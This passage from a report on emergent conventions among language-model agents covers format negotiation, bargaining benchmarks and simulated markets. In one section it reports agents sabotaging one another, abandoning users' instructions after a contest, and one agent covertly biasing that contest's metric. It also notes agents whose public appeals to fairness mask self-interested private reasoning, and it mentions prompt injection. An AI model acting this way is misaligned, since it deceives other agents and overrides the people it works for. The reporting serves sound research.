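These codes were arbitrary, as the definition of a convention requires. In one group, a single agent played with five cooperative partners, and each pair used the symbols differently. Correlations between the pairs' patterns of use ranged from about −0.2 to 0.3, so the group had no common code.

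Cao and colleagues connect the failure of the self-interested agents to an older result in game theory, that free, unverifiable messages become less useful as interests diverge. If a symbol meant "I badly want the cherries", a selfish agent would have reason to send it every time, so its partner would have reason to ignore it. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games would help, because an agent that remembered a lie could punish it. The game theory result suggests that the buyer and seller of the lamp should agree on a new format more easily for delivery dates, which both want to get right, than for reservation prices, which both have reason to misstate.

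Unlike earlier agents, language-model agents already share a language, so they don't need to build up meaning from random symbols. Their models also don't change while they trade, so the kind of drift seen in 2017 can't happen during a sale, and a new format lasts only if someone records it.

### How Agora turns a conversation into a format

Agora, the meta-protocol introduced earlier, provides that record. In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) designed it to address the cost of communication between agents. Agents can express almost any request in natural language, but running a large model to write and read every message is expensive. Ordinary software is cheap to run, but a programmer has to build it for each kind of request.

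In their first demonstration, an agent running on Meta's Llama 3 manages bookings for a London tour company, and another running on OpenAI's GPT-4o supplies weather forecasts. At first the tour agent asks in plain English what the weather will be on a certain day, and the weather agent looks it up and replies in a sentence. Both need their language models to do this.

After some exchanges of this kind, the tour agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable format. It doesn't, so the two negotiate one. The tour agent proposes that a request should contain a date and a location, and that the reply should contain a temperature, an amount of rain and a description. The weather agent specifies that dates will take the form year-month-day, temperatures will be in Celsius, rain will be in millimetres, and the description will be "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy". The tour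 agent accepts.

The agents then write the agreement up as a protocol document, a plain-text description complete enough for another agent to follow without having seen the discussion. Agora identifies each document by its hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the text, so no central body has to assign names or numbers. Two agents that cite the same hash can be confident that they mean the same document, because changing the text changes the hash.

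From then on, a request contains the message, the hash and a list of places to download the document. A receiver that doesn't have the document can fetch it, check it against the hash and store it. It can also reject the request if it can't use the format.

Each agent can now have its model write a routine, ordinary code that produces or answers messages in the agreed format. The routine handles later requests without running the model. One side can use a routine while the other still uses its model, because the messages are in the same format either way. If a routine fails, the agents go back to natural language.

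Finally, other agents can reuse the document. If the weather agent goes offline, the tour agent can offer the same format to a different forecaster, even one that uses a different model and database. An agreement between two agents could then become a convention among many. A later forecaster might use Celsius only because the agents that contact it expect Celsius, although Fahrenheit would have worked equally well.

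### A network of 100 agents

Marro and colleagues then built a network of 85 assistants that made requests for users and 15 servers that offered services such as hotel rooms, taxis and food. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This mixture is useful evidence because each population in the naming-game studies consisted of copies of one model.

With Agora, the network handled 1,000 queries for $7.67 in model fees, compared with $36.23 when the agents used natural language throughout. Natural-language messages still made up 54 per cent of the $7.67. Checking whether existing documents were suitable took 22 per cent and writing routines took 17 per cent. Negotiating formats took only 6 per cent because it happened rarely, although it was the most expensive activity each time.

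Marro and colleagues report that agents reached a "decentralised consensus" on formats as documents spread. In their main example, a food order, an assistant contacts a restaurant, the restaurant contacts a delivery service, and the delivery service checks the traffic with another agent. The order goes through even though no agent has information about the whole chain.

Much of this followed from the design. The researchers connected the servers by hand, so the delivery service already knew which agent had traffic data, though not what information that agent needed or in what form. They also programmed the moments at which agents would consider a new format:

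| Event | What the software made the agent do |
|---|---|
| An assistant has contacted the same server 3 times about one type of task | Look for a suitable existing document |
| The assistant has done so 5 times and found none | Negotiate a new format with the server |
| A server has handled 10 natural-language exchanges, with any assistants, since its last negotiation | Ask the current assistant to negotiate |

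Three databases stored the documents, and after every ten queries one of them passed its collection to its neighbours. From the start, the software contained the ideas that a format would save money and that other agents might want to use it, so the agents didn't have to discover either. In the weather demonstration, the tour agent opens the discussion by saying that it is there to negotiate a protocol and listing rules for doing so, which suggests that its prompt had assigned it the task.

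The models decided the content of the formats. Separate groups of agents sometimes wrote different documents for similar tasks, which shows that the researchers hadn't fixed the result and that several formats would have worked. When agents preferred different formats, a simple rule let the sender choose. So the formats were emergent in the sense used here, but the decision to have formats, the timing and the means of spreading them were not.

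It is harder to tell whether any of the formats became a convention. An assistant chose among documents partly by checking what the server supported, so its choice depended on evidence about the other agent. But the comparison run removed Agora altogether, so it measures how much money the whole system saved. It can't show whether agents would have proposed formats without the counters, or whether they would have abandoned a popular format if enough others had stopped using it.

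Agents can also share a format that they did not create. Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026), in *LLM-X*, describe an exchange for personal agents in which every message must be of a predefined type, such as a call for proposals, an offer or an acceptance. A gateway checks each message and blocks any that doesn't fit. In their tests, the 5 to 12 agents that bid for work were scripted Python programs standing in for language models. The tests show how fast the exchange runs, but not whether language models would agree on a format by themselves.

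### When a format pays for itself

Negotiating a format makes financial sense only if the agents will use it often enough. Let *F* be the one-off cost of agreeing the format and writing the routines, *c*ₙ the cost of one exchange in natural language, and *c*ᵣ the cost of one exchange by routine. After *N* exchanges, the agents have spent *Nc*ₙ without the format or *F* + *Nc*ᵣ with it. The two are equal when

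*N* = *F* / (*c*ₙ − *c*ᵣ)

If agreeing on a format costs $0.50, each natural-language exchange costs $0.02 and running a routine costs almost nothing, the agents break even after 0.50 / 0.02 = 25 exchanges. In the weather demonstration, Marro and colleagues measured a one-off cost of $0.043 and an average of $0.020 per natural-language exchange, so the format paid for itself by the third use.

The table shows how the result changes in two other invented cases. In the first, only one side writes a routine, so the other side's model still has to run. In the second, one exchange in five has to return to natural language.

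| Case | *F* | *c*ₙ | *c*ᵣ | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $0.50 | $0.02 | about 0 | 25 |
| Weather demonstration | $0.043 | $0.02 | about 0 | 3 |
| Only one side uses a routine | $0.50 | $0.02 | $0.01 | 50 |
| One exchange in five returns to natural language | $0.50 | $0.02 | $0.004 | 32 |

A seller that deals with thousands of buyers can reach 25 exchanges in an hour, but only if those buyers accept the same format, while a buyer who wants one lamp will never reach 25 with the same seller. Busy agents therefore have a reason to propose and publish formats. An agent that arrives later can download a format that others paid to negotiate, and pay only to check it and write its own routine. Formats should therefore tend to spread from the busiest sellers, and their buyers may have little say in them.

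The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes. The weather agents' document defines a location only as a string of text. A request about Springfield, the ambiguous name in the example from Yuan and colleagues, could produce a forecast for the wrong town, whereas a language model could have asked which one the customer meant. Agora's return to natural language doesn't help, because a valid answer about the wrong place doesn't look like a failure. If one exchange in 100 contains such a mistake and each mistake costs the customer $5, the average loss is $0.05 per exchange, more than the $0.02 that the routine saves.

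### Agreeing on a procedure

Agents may also need to agree on a procedure, such as who pays first or how to settle a dispute. This is harder than agreeing on a date format because the choice of procedure can decide who wins. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents invented a procedure under these conditions, though over a software project rather than a sale.

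The researchers gave three copies of the same model incompatible tasks. Each copy had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, but the program could end up in only one of the three. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and each model went through 120 episodes. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the design.

With every model tested, the agents soon interpreted the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another's work. The researchers classified each outcome as a win by force, a surrender by all but one agent, a truce, or an unsettled conflict. A truce required all three agents to agree, either to stand down or to adopt some other solution.

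Mythos 5, the newest model Anthropic names in its results for this experiment, reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes. In some of the Mythos 5 episodes, one agent had already won by force before it reversed its actions and accepted a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic concludes that the ability to settle such conflicts doesn't simply improve with a model's other abilities.

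In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised in written notes, removed the obstacles they had created, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to decide. In "several episodes" with Mythos 5, the agents settled the conflict themselves by agreeing to build the program in each language, compare the versions' performance and let the winner take over the project. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust version won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript accepted the result.

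Both losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. Because the instructions were incompatible, at least two users would not get what they had asked for, but asking a human would have let people choose which two. The contest was also decided by performance rather than by the users' reasons. A company might want TypeScript because its staff can maintain it, even if the program runs slower. Anthropic describes no instruction that allowed the agents to give up their tasks if they lost a contest.

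The contest was also biased, because the Rust agent had looked for measures that the others would accept as fair but that would probably favour Rust. Its written reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The three agents were in effect bargaining over the rules, and the one that proposed them gained an advantage. In a market, a seller's agent could do the same by suggesting that a dispute over a fair price be settled using a list of recent sales that contains mostly expensive ones.

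The contest meets some of the criteria for an emergent convention. The agents weren't instructed to hold it, all three followed it, and they could have settled the dispute another way, such as by drawing lots or letting the first arrival continue. But the results don't show that the practice lasted beyond a single dispute. Anthropic doesn't give an exact count of the contests or report whether an agent that had been through one would expect another in the next dispute. For now, the contest is better evidence that agents can make an agreement and keep it, even when it works against their original goals, than that they form customs for settling disputes.

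The agents were also copies of one model, which may have made them unusually likely to accept each other's proposals. Anthropic saw how alike such copies can be in another experiment, where 30 agents started work on a game at the same time and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". An observer who saw only the names might have inferred that the agents had agreed on one. A contest between agents from different companies would be a better test, since they might have different ideas of a fair comparison.

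Agents also need some way to make proposals. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on practices and protocols might prevent such failures, but says the result would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on the underlying model's tendency to collaborate.

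## Habits of offer and concession in bargaining

The agents that settled their software dispute with a contest were bargaining over a procedure, but buyers and sellers mostly bargain over price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Language-model agents often settle on a price somewhere between the two sides' offers, and some models consistently drive harder bargains than others. These habits could be conventions that agents hold one another to, or each model could have learned them in training.

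### What bargaining theory predicts

In an alternating-offers game, one side proposes a price and the other either accepts it or proposes a different one. They take turns until someone accepts or time runs out. Suppose the lamp's seller still won't go below £40, but this buyer will pay up to £80. The surplus is £40, and a price of £60 would divide it equally.

Rubinstein's model explains how such bargaining ends by giving each side a cost of delay. A gain that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction of its value now, and this fraction is called the discount factor. Let it be *b* for the buyer and *s* for the seller. Let *x* be the buyer's share of the surplus when the buyer proposes, and *y* the seller's share when the seller proposes. The proposer only has to offer the other side as much as it would get by waiting a round and making its own proposal, so

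1 − *x* = *s* × *y* and 1 − *y* = *b* × *x*

which gives

*x* = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *b* × *s*)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the proposer's share *x* is 0.53, so the buyer offers about £59 and the seller accepts. If the seller went first, it would ask for about £61. If the buyer's discount factor is only 0.4, its share as proposer falls to 0.16 and the price rises to about £74.

In this model, the two sides don't haggle because the first offer is just good enough to accept. The more patient side gets a better deal, and an absurd opening price achieves nothing.

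### Splitting the difference

Agents that can't see each other's limits can't work out an equal split of the surplus, though they can still settle midway between their offers. If the seller would accept as little as £40 and the buyer would pay up to £80, an ask of £90 and a bid of £50 have a midpoint of £70, which gives the seller a gain of £30 and the buyer only £10.

The seller does better because it exaggerated more. Its ask was £50 above its limit, while the buyer's bid was £30 below its own limit. Splitting the difference raises the price £10 above £60, which is half the gap between the two exaggerations.

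| Seller's ask | Buyer's bid | Midpoint | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £80 | £40 | £60 | £20 | £20 |
| £90 | £50 | £70 | £30 | £10 |
| £90 | £30 | £60 | £20 | £20 |
| £120 | £50 | £85 | No deal | No deal |

When a buyer and seller split the difference between bid and ask, every extra £10 on the ask adds £5 to the price, until the midpoint passes the buyer's limit and the sale falls through. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a version of this rule in 1983 in which both sides submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The buyer tends to bid below their true limit, and the seller to ask above theirs. If each limit is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, then in the best-known equilibrium they trade only when the buyer's limit is at least £25 above the seller's, so they miss some deals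 that would have benefited both.

Splitting the difference can sustain the custom of padding listing prices described in the sale of the lamp, because each side has to exaggerate if it expects the other to.

"Meeting in the middle" can also refer to two procedures. In the first, one agent proposes £70 and the other accepts. In the second, the agents take turns moving halfway to the other's latest offer. If the seller starts, it comes down to £70, the buyer goes up to £60, the seller comes down to £65, and the offers approach £63.33. If the buyer starts, they approach £76.67. Whoever concedes first in the second procedure gives up two thirds of the gap, so it matters whether both agents have the same procedure in mind.

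### Haggling in AgenticPay

*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) is a benchmark of 111 bargaining tasks, ranging from a single buyer and seller to markets with several of each. The goods range from a used phone to a whole business. Each agent has a secret price limit. The buyer speaks first in each round, every message must contain one price, and a deal requires both agents to name the same price within 20 rounds. In the main test, the same model played all the buyers and sellers, and each task ran once.

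In a sample dialogue between two GPT-5.2 agents, the buyer offers $120 for a winter jacket and the seller asks $140. Their next offers, starting with the buyer's, are $130, $135, $132, $134 and $133, which the seller accepts. If each agent had always moved exactly halfway to the other's last offer, the price would have approached $133.33. Two Claude agents bargain over a holiday flat in nearly the same way, with offers of $700, $785, $740 and $760, before the buyer suggests splitting the difference at $750. These dialogues are illustrations, though, and Liu and colleagues don't count how often agents bargain this way.

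Part of the pattern comes from the instructions. Both agents are told to close a deal only when they believe the price is "reasonably balanced", and the seller is also told to seek a deal that benefits both parties. An agent that looks for a middle price is therefore roughly following its instructions. The prompts don't mention taking turns to halve the gap, so that behaviour is more likely to have emerged on its own.

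Weaker models sometimes used the language of compromise without compromising. In a dialogue between two Llama 3.1 8B agents over a Rolex, the buyer opened at $9,200 and the seller at $9,500. The seller kept offering to meet the buyer halfway, but both prices climbed. When time ran out, the buyer was at $10,150 and the seller at $10,450, still $300 apart. The seller's offers look like recall from training data, and an observer who counted phrases such as "meet you halfway" would have wrongly recorded a strong norm of compromise.

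Llama 3.1 8B failed to reach a deal in 54 tasks, and in 46 per cent of those the two sides had at some point been within $5 of each other. Qwen3-14B had 23 failures, and the two sides had come that close in 43 per cent of them. Splitting the difference would have closed these deals, so the agents either had no shared rule for small gaps or had one that was too weak to work. The three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, closed every deal.

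Sellers did better than buyers with all five models. AgenticPay scores each side of a successful deal as

0.99^(*t* − 1) × (45 + 55*r*)

where *t* is the round in which they agreed and *r* is that side's share of the surplus. GPT-5.2 averaged 81.1 as a seller and 58.5 as a buyer, which corresponds to roughly 70 per cent of the surplus for the seller and 30 per cent for the buyer. The split for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearer 60 to 40.

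Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain more persuasive selling than shrewd buying. At least two other explanations are possible. The seller may start from a better anchor, because its prompt supplies an opening price and the buyer's doesn't. The buyer also speaks first, so it is the first to concede after both sides have made opening offers. If each side in turn concedes half the remaining gap, conceding first is enough to make the buyer give up two thirds of the original gap. Giving the buyer an opening price, or letting the seller speak first, would help separate these explanations.

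Changing the agents' personalities also had a large effect. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 with different character descriptions and gave higher scores to deals that were quicker and more equal. An aggressive seller's deals scored 92.7 with a budget-conscious buyer and 44.1 with a buyer described as a busy professional. One line in a prompt can therefore outweigh the model's own bargaining habits.

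### A supply contract with hidden demand

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a harder problem, in which private information affects the size of the best order as well as the price. A seller makes goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Unsold units are worth nothing. The best order is 80 units for a high-demand buyer, which gives a surplus of about $2,161, and 40 units for a low-demand buyer, which gives about $961.

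A high-demand buyer has a reason to hide its demand. Suppose the seller offers a contract for 40 units at a total price of $1,600. A low-demand buyer would expect a profit of about $561. A high-demand buyer that posed as a low-demand one would sell all 40 units for $2,400 and make $800. The seller therefore has to let the high-demand buyer make at least $800 on an order of 80 units to get it to reveal its demand by placing that order.

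The seller can reduce that sum by making the small order slightly smaller. The fortieth unit is worth $60 to a high-demand buyer, which is almost certain to sell it, but only $30 to a low-demand buyer, which has an even chance of selling it. Removing that unit therefore hurts an impostor, a high-demand buyer posing as a low-demand one, more than it hurts a real low-demand buyer. Economists call this screening, or signalling when the buyer itself chooses terms that an impostor would not want.

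Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the offers it sees. They took the model from a 2015 paper by Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu. In this equilibrium, if the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts in round one. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round two. Equilibrium bargaining lasts an average of 1.25 rounds across the experiment's conditions.

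In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with a copy of themselves 240 times. The prompts gave both agents the costs, the resale price and both discount factors, but not the equilibrium strategy. In each turn, an agent made or answered a formal offer, wrote a message to the other agent and wrote down its private reasoning. Each negotiation could last up to ten rounds.

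The agents reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus, but they took 2.98 rounds on average. Once Liang and Xu applied the discount factors, the agents kept 66.2 per cent of the surplus, compared with 96.4 per cent in the benchmark. The companies' flagship models took an average of 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for their oldest and weakest models.

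Buyers that went first proposed an average of 77.8 units if demand was high and 41.6 if it was low, which revealed their type much as the theory predicts. Sellers that went first proposed an average of 60.5 units, which is almost exactly halfway between 80 and 40 and suits neither type of buyer. Negotiations took just as long when the buyer opened, which suggests that the sellers' compromise did not cause the delays. In negotiations the buyer opened, the agents had largely settled the quantity and were haggling over the price.

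The median price was $40 a unit for both types of buyer, which is a round number and also a third of the way from the seller's cost to the resale price. Agents may have settled on $40 because they expected others to see it as the obvious price, which could make it a convention of the kind Schelling's work on prominent options predicts. Equally, each model may tend to choose round numbers. Repeating the experiment with a cost of $37 and a resale price of $73 would show whether agents choose round numbers or a fraction of the range. Changing their partners' behaviour would show whether expectations affect the price.

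Patience affected the division of the surplus less than the benchmark implies. With discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, buyers got 40.2 per cent of the surplus, compared with a benchmark of about 13 per cent. When these were reversed, buyers got 70.9 per cent, compared with a benchmark of about 91 per cent. Liang and Xu describe this as compression towards equal division.

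The averages don't show that agents were aiming for an equal split, because agents that paid too little attention to the discount factors would produce similar averages without any idea of fairness. Individual deals also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points in the buyer's share. Patience, model strength, the buyer's type and the order of play together explained only about 15 per cent of this variation, and patience accounted for most of that.

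The way buyers hid their demand provides similar evidence. Liang and Xu used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify each turn. In its classifications, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8 per cent of their turns, while low-demand buyers did the opposite in 1.3 per cent. The theory predicts more posing when the buyer is impatient, because an impatient buyer has more to lose from being found out, but the agents posed least in that condition. They seem to use the tactic without adjusting it to how much it is worth, as one would expect of a learned habit.

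The agents did not always keep to price limits either. Both sides had instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money. The flagship models always obeyed, but 36.2 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's agreements lost money for one side. In one case, a seller offered 45 units for $900 and wrongly wrote that this would cover its costs of $1,350.

### The same bargaining without words

Liang and Xu then repeated the main experiment with the messages removed, so that agents could only exchange numbers and accept or reject them.

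| | With messages | Formal offers only |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Share of possible surplus captured | 95.4% | 92.8% |

The main patterns did not change: agents reached good deals slowly, stronger models captured more of the surplus, and different companies' models differed in whom they favoured. Five of the nine models divided the surplus about as before. The exceptions included GPT-5-mini, whose buyers' share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent.

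This rules out language as the only explanation. If agents had been coordinating through phrases such as "let's meet in the middle", their habits should have largely disappeared along with the phrases. The habits might still be conventions, since people can coordinate through a series of numbers alone, but they would have to be conventions about offers rather than wording.

In 56.5 per cent of turns, the same classifier found a public appeal to fairness alongside purely self-interested private reasoning. Liang and Xu treat this figure as exploratory because no human checked the labels. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that an agent splits the difference for the reason it states.

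Removing the discount factors from the prompts lengthened negotiations from 3.39 rounds to 4.02 but left the other patterns in place. The prompts had also told agents that the proposer gets a larger share, but this had little effect on the split. Buyers got 54.1 per cent when they opened and 52.8 per cent when they didn't. The small difference also weakens the suggestion that conceding first explains the sellers' advantage in AgenticPay, at least as a general rule.

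### When an even split wastes value

When agents bargain over a single price, any division of the surplus is equally efficient, but an even split of two goods can leave both sides worse off than they need to be. Albayaydh and Zhao used this to test whether agents would look beyond an even split. Two agents had to divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the second had the opposite values.

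If the first agent gets a fraction *a* of A and a fraction *b* of B, their joint score is

300 + 100 × (*a* − *b*)

Splitting both goods equally gives the agents 300 points in total, as does giving one agent 70 per cent of each good. The best total is 400, which requires the first agent to take all of A and the second all of B. An even split is therefore only 75 per cent efficient, and each agent gets 150 points instead of 200.

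Albayaydh and Zhao tested two Llama models under three conditions. In the first, the agents talked freely. In the second, they had to use message types for offering, accepting and leaving, which were designed to be sent inside Agent2Agent tasks. Each offer had to give a separate share for each good. In the third, software also checked every message and sent back any that broke the rules. Each condition had 30 trials, and the same model played both sides.

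| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message types | Fixed types with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

These are average efficiencies in trials where the software detected an agreement. In free conversation, both models' results were almost exactly what they would have been without trading one good for the other. With fixed messages, Llama 4 Scout reached 83.5 per cent, which by the formula corresponds to the first agent taking about 67 units of A and 33 of B. This is only a rough guide because the values varied somewhat between trials.

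Albayaydh and Zhao think that agents default to an even split because it sounds fair, and suggest that training models to be agreeable may contribute. The averages can't establish this, because an unequal split of both goods or a mixture of good and bad trades would produce the same 75 per cent. One of the conversations they print ended with 60 units of A and 40 of B for one agent, which is close to even but does include a small trade. The averages do show that agents missed most of the gains available, and that a form with a separate box for each good helped one model find some of them.

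The software checks mainly made results more consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of efficiency fell from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points. One rule bars an agent from worsening its own offer twice in a row without giving a reason, so some of the concession behaviour under this protocol comes from the rule rather than the agents. If a market adopted the rule and its agents began to concede at every second turn, that pattern would not count as emergent.

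In a run with Llama 3.1 8B, Albayaydh and Zhao's software counted three free conversations as failures. When the researchers read them, they found that two had ended in real agreements. The software missed them because the agent had not written "ACCEPT" in the expected way. In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs. They reached agreement in one of 24 attempts, so the task supports no conclusion about habits.

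### Which styles won a competition

People who deploy agents will adjust their prompts to get better deals. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) studied this through an international competition in which participants wrote and refined prompts for agents that then negotiated with one another. According to Liang and Xu, 286 people took part and the agents held 182,812 negotiations.

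Warmth, dominance and planning all affected performance, as they do in established theories of human negotiation. Those theories fit less well with chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in writing before it answers, and with prompt injection, in which an agent's message contains text meant to override the other agent's instructions.

Results like these could lead people to prompt their agents to bargain in a friendly way. If the practice spread through a market, it would look much like a convention, but it would not be emergent behaviour among the agents, because people would have written it into the prompts after seeing what worked. An agent has to respond to what its partners do to learn a local custom, but prompt injection shows that an agent can be manipulated if it follows whatever text it receives.

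In Liang and Xu's run without messages, agents could not express warmth because their offers contained only a quantity and a payment. The models still differed in how much surplus they obtained, which limits how far the finding about warmth extends.

### Habits that travel with the model

The best evidence on where these habits come from is Liang and Xu's experiment pairing different companies' flagship models. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus for each pairing, including those of a model with itself.

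| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro sells | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.2 gets the least as a buyer and Qwen3-Max the most, no matter which model is selling. Qwen3-Max also gives away the most as a seller, no matter which model is buying. If each model has one number for its strength as a buyer and another for its weakness as a seller, the sum of the buyer's strength and the seller's weakness matches all nine results to within three percentage points.

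Liang and Xu stress that bargaining power depends on the partner, and the results for mixed pairs could not have been predicted from those of models paired with themselves. But the pattern across the whole table is what we would expect if each model had a fixed habit for each role. If pairs had worked out their own ways of dealing, some pairs' results should have differed clearly from the sum of the two models' habits. This is evidence against pair-specific customs, but it does not prove there were none, because averages could hide adjustments that cancel out.

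The agents' private reasoning suggests what their habits are. Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus in its first offer. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs. Qwen3-Max, as a seller, tended to respond with its cost plus a margin. An extreme opening gains more against a partner that moves towards it, as in the lamp example, and opening payments in these negotiations were correlated with final payments. The experimenters did not assign the openings at random, however, so the openings may not have caused the difference in final payments.

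Model strength explains only part of the pattern. Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model did better as both buyer and seller. GPT-5.2 got 52.3 per cent when buying from GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent when buying from GPT-5.2. Stronger models also did better in Project Deal, Anthropic's trial market for employees' belongings. But Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller against the other two companies' flagships, even though it captured nearly all the available surplus when it bargained with itself.

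A model's habits can also change with the task. The Qwen models in Liang and Xu's experiment favoured the buyer at all three levels of strength, but Qwen3-14B favoured the seller in AgenticPay. The two experiments used different Qwen models, prompts and goods, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. Neither experiment alone is enough to establish how Qwen models bargain in general.

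Liang and Xu, Liu and colleagues, and Albayaydh and Zhao all started their negotiations without a record of earlier deals, so no convention could build up over time. The naming-game agents had needed such a record to reach agreement.

An experiment could test whether agents that usually halve the gap between bid and ask would adopt a different split from past deals. Researchers could give one group a history of deals that closed three fifths of the way from the bid to the ask, and a second group the same number of deals that closed at the midpoint. If both groups still halved the gap, the halving would be the model's own habit. If each group followed its history, researchers could let the agents trade freely to see whether the practice lasted, and introduce a few agents that always refused it to see whether the rest gave it up.

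Copying alone would not make the practice a convention. A seller that proposes three fifths only because that fraction appears repeatedly in its prompt would propose it even to a buyer known to reject it. One test would be to tell the seller that one buyer always settles at the midpoint. A seller that acts on its expectations should then switch to the midpoint for that buyer alone, while a seller that is only copying should keep proposing three fifths.

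## Accepting, paying and repricing in simulated markets

Most of the bargaining experiments paired one buyer with one seller, so the buyer never had to decide when to stop looking. With many sellers, a buyer has to choose whom to contact, whether to wait for more offers and when to pay. An agent that runs a business also has to decide when to change its prices. Researchers have now recorded these decisions in large simulated markets, where agents running on different models often behave alike. It is hard to tell whether the agents are responding to one another or just have the same habit.

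### A purchase in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that a team based mainly at Microsoft built to study this. Assistant agents buy for customers, and service agents sell for invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A central server keeps the list of businesses, passes on messages and handles the money.

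One sample customer, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent sends a search query, and the server returns the names and descriptions of some restaurants. The agent then asks any number of them about the dish, the price and the amenities. A restaurant that wants the order sends a proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices in a fixed form. To accept, Alice's agent sends a payment that cites the proposal's number, and the server records the transaction.

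Only businesses can send proposals, so a customer's agent that wants a lower price has to ask for it in an ordinary message. Paying and accepting are a single action, so the agents can't develop a custom about which comes first.

Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price and *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If flautas cost $11 on average, Alice's order is worth $22 to her. Paying $10 at a suitable restaurant leaves her $12 better off, while paying $10 at one without live music leaves her $10 worse off. Choosing the wrong restaurant therefore costs her far more than overpaying by a dollar or two.

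### How well the agents bought

The researchers tested commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and three smaller open-weight models, all from 2025 or earlier. They compared the customers' total score with the best possible total and with the results of some simple rules. When the agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models did better than a rule that picked at random among businesses with the right items, and better than one that picked the cheapest of those businesses without checking the amenities.

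When the server gave each agent the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible total. Bansal and colleagues name GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Microsoft's summary of the work, *Magentic Marketplace*, names GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two versions of Claude Sonnet.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' purchases worse. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total score fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but Microsoft reports that its customers' total score still fell, from about 1,700 to 1,350. The agents tend to accept early proposals, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting more unsuitable businesses makes those proposals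 more likely to be bad.

### First-proposal bias

First-proposal bias is the tendency to accept the first offer received without comparing later ones. Bansal and colleagues measured it by recording whether each agent paid for the first, second or third proposal to arrive. Microsoft's summary gives these shares:

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
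| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that answering first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The bias towards the first proposal was weakest when GPT-4.1 agents hired contractors. The agents chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a 4.5-fold advantage. The order of the search results mattered much less, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally among three identical businesses wherever they appeared.

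The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact ratios. Every share in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each row is based on about 15 purchases. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal 14 times and the third once, and switching one choice from the first to the third would have cut its ratio from 14 to 6.5.

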